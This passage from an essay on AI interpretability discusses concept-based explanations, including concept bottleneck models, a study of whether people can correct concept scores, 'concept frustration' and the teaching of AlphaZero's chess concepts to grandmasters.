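We can also ask people further questions, such as which way the stripes run or whether a tiger's are wider. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes how Irene Pepperberg asked a parrot called Alex what was the same or different about two objects, such as their colour or shape. He could answer even for objects he had never seen. This is a reason to credit Alex with a concept of colour and not just a trained response to it, and nobody had to explain his visual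 system first. A "striped" score is a single number, which isn't enough to answer most such questions. But researchers can approximate them by changing one property of a picture at a time, and a detector that passes enough of these tests deserves some of the trust we give to people.

Zerilli sees one advantage in using a program to score risk, because it has no hidden motives, whereas a parole officer may give respectable reasons for releasing a prisoner while concealing a personal connection. But a wrong concept name can still mislead people, even if nobody means it to.

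### Contesting a decision

One of Zerilli's examples is a network that, as LIME revealed, distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a husky's owner learns that the network classified her dog as a wolf because of the snow, she can reject the classification, because snow isn't part of a wolf. She doesn't need to know how the network detects snow. It would hardly matter if the detector responded to any white background, because that would be an equally bad reason.

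Giving a concept the wrong name does more harm when the name sounds like a good reason for the decision. Suppose a bank's model has a score called "low income" that actually tracks the applicant's neighbourhood. An applicant with a low income will probably accept that as the reason for a refusal, although she would have strong grounds to object to the real one. To contest a decision, people need evidence that the concept's name is right and that the model used the concept, but they don't need an explanation of how the model detects it.

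Sometimes even a correct explanation leaves people unable to judge a decision. Zerilli mentions a system that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively. Nobody would discover this reason by studying how the system detects asthma.

### Correcting a concept score

To correct a score, a person has to be able to tell whether the concept is present, and the model has to use the score in the sense of its name. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether CBMs help people make better decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs into two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Each model used six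 concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned people to four kinds of support, with these results:

| What people saw | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

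For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. Concepts did help when the model was wrong, as people who saw them but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time in those cases, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. For sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, but neither did significantly better than people who saw only the answer.

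People were more likely to change wrong scores than right ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where it is less clear what counts as "time pressure", they changed 22% and 9%. People judged 88% of the sparrows correctly when they had changed at least one score, and 79% when they had changed none. For emails, the difference was not significant.

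About a third of the people who could change the scores never did. Without them, that group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that just reaches statistical significance. Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs can help if the task seems hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people use them. But this comparison excludes less active people from only one group. They doubt that this fully explains the result, since excluding such people made no difference for emails. The gain over the model alone is also small, since the model was right 80% of the time.

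The usual labels for these photographs describe the species rather than what each picture shows. Bogani and colleagues avoided this problem in the sparrow study by choosing pictures in which all six concepts were visible and checking the labels by hand. In ordinary use, the bird might have its back to the camera, and a person would then have no basis for correcting "striped chest".

Earlier studies were smaller. Bogani and colleagues describe one by Furby and colleagues (2025), with 13 people per group, which found some evidence that changing concepts improved people's results in a Blackjack task. In another, by Das and colleagues (2023), concept-based explanations helped people get better at two games, but the improvement was in their later play without help. None of these experiments seems to have tested whether explaining how the model detects its concepts would help, so they don't show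 whether such an explanation is worth having. They do suggest that people can make good corrections without one.

### Predicting new cases and finding hidden flaws

A person can know which concept mattered to a model's output and still be unable to predict what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs. Páez cites an experiment in which heat maps did very little to help people predict a network's answers for new pictures. In another, rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice, but did not help them predict its advice in new situations.

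Suppose a park wants to use a zebra classifier with infrared cameras at night. Its staff would need to know how the stripe detector responds to infrared pictures, and the most direct way to find out is to test it on some. An explanation of how the detector works is more valuable when nobody can collect the new pictures in advance or predict what they will be like.

People looking for a hidden flaw have this problem from the start, because they don't know which test would reveal it. Zerilli accepts that repairing a malfunction may require studying closely how the system works. A list of concepts can even hinder the search, since an explanation drawn from it can't include anything else. If nobody had listed "snow", a concept-based explanation of the wolf network might have attributed its classifications to fur or ears. Adding "snow" to the list would solve that problem, but only because we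 already have a word for it.

### Properties without names

Freiesleben reviews the evidence on whether networks learn human concepts, meaning concepts that at least one person uses and can communicate about. He concludes that they probably learn some human concepts and some that aren't human. Parts of a network trained for one task often work well in another, so the network must have learned features that are useful beyond one set of pictures. Results from TCAV suggest that some of these features match human concepts. But if networks used only the features people use, noise that people can't see wouldn't fool them. Features that people ignore can still be reliable, as when a network might recognise sweaters by a fine texture while people go by the shape.

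Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. TCAV can't find them, because someone has to supply examples of each concept. He is also sceptical of claims that single units in a network stand for human concepts. One influential study counted a unit as a concept detector if the region where it was most active and the region people had labelled with the concept overlapped by at least 4% of their combined area. Even the best examples it showed reached only about 30%.

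Boge doubts that present networks have concepts at all, and proposes that they develop *functional concept proxies*. A proxy does everything a concept would do within some set of tasks $T$, but fails to in some task outside $T$. A network might, for example, name dogs as reliably as a person does but fail at a task that requires knowing how dogs are related to legs, fur and ears. It is helpful to think of concept detectors as proxies of this kind. As long as the inputs stay within $T$, we can treat "it detected stripes" much as we would if a person had said it. But the definition doesn't specify where $T$ ends, so we have to find that out by testing the detector or studying its mechanism.

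Boge's main worry is about science. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioners, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed by similar tricks, such as detecting snow. Boge describes the reverse case as the *Actually Smart Hans* problem, in which a network may succeed because it detects a real and general feature of the world for which no scientist has a concept. We might then have excellent predictions and a correct list of every human concept in the network, but still no explanation of why it does so well.

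### When known concepts don't fit together

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a list of concepts lacks something a model uses. They imagine people who think the earth is flat and describe every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. These people expect one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which makes no sense without the concept "depth".

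The definition compares directions in activation space, using similarities that run from −1 to 1. Let $Z$ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be their similarities to an unnamed direction found by a sparse autoencoder. The three are *frustrated* if

$$\text{sign}(Z) \neq \text{sign}(S_1 S_2).$$

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.7 to each other, and similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 to the unnamed direction. The three are frustrated because the product of the last two similarities, 0.2, is positive while −0.7 is negative. The size of that product measures how strongly they are frustrated. When computing the similarities, Parisini and colleagues give more weight to differences in the activations that affect a classifier's answer, especially when the classifier is undecided.

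Calling frustration a contradiction, as they do, is too strong. Frustration only violates the expectation that two things that both resemble a third will also resemble each other. For example, positive tone, negative tone and emotional intensity are frustrated in news headlines because intense headlines can be positive or negative, which is not inconsistent.

In 600 simulated datasets, frustration between the known and unknown concepts made concept bottleneck models less accurate about both the known concepts and the final answer than when the unknown concepts fitted in with the known ones. An ordinary network did about equally well in both cases, so the task wasn't harder. The measure also rose with frustration, but a version that ignored the task didn't reliably rise.

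Parisini and colleagues then trained two CBMs to detect sarcasm in headlines. One had concepts for positive and negative tone, and the other also had a concept for intensity. They trained another pair to tell gulls from terns, with "solid wing pattern" as the added concept. In both tasks, adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison used ten overlapping splits of one dataset and gave a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They had also chosen the missing concept themselves, knowing that it formed a frustrated triple with the other two. So the measure seems to respond when a concept is missing, but nobody has yet used it to find a concept they didn't already have. Even if it identified the right direction in activation space, someone would still have to work out what that direction represents.

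### Learning the machine's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts, which they think would make researchers less likely to assume a familiar meaning. For example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it detects "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Similarly, "the model detected striped$_M$" is true even if the detector responds to dry grass, but readers learn very little from it until someone finds out what striped$_M$ is.

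Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words for concepts are useful, even though we may be able to describe those concepts at length with existing words. Without a word for "house", we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". To demonstrate their approach, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing its other weights. Some of these words taught it human concepts, such as a limit on response length. Another stood for the model's own notion of a good response, so people could use it in a request to see what kind of response the model considers good. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

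In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught people machine concepts without coining any words. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and test for one by checking whether teaching it helps someone else with a task. They searched AlphaZero's activations for vectors that could account for a sequence of moves, preferring those with few non-zero entries. They kept a vector only if it helped another program that hadn't known the concept, and only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

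They then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue attacking on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose. A before-and-after comparison of four people can't rule out that practice helped, but the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans.

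Grounding means something different when people have to learn the concept. People already know what "striped" means, so if they and the detector disagree, the detector is wrong. With a concept from AlphaZero, the program's use sets the standard and the learner can be wrong. We can say a person has the concept once they apply it to new positions as AlphaZero does, which is how we would test someone who had just learned "ochre". The grandmasters didn't need to know how AlphaZero computes the concept, and they probably couldn't say how they recognise it. A learner can pick up a similar concept instead, so a good test would include positions where the two lead to different moves.

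Some machine concepts may be impossible to teach in this way. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond their abilities, which is why it helped to start with world champions. But no expert can see the noise that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so example pictures won't teach anyone to recognise it. Researchers could magnify the noise or describe it mathematically, but a reader still couldn't look at the photograph to check an explanation that cited it.
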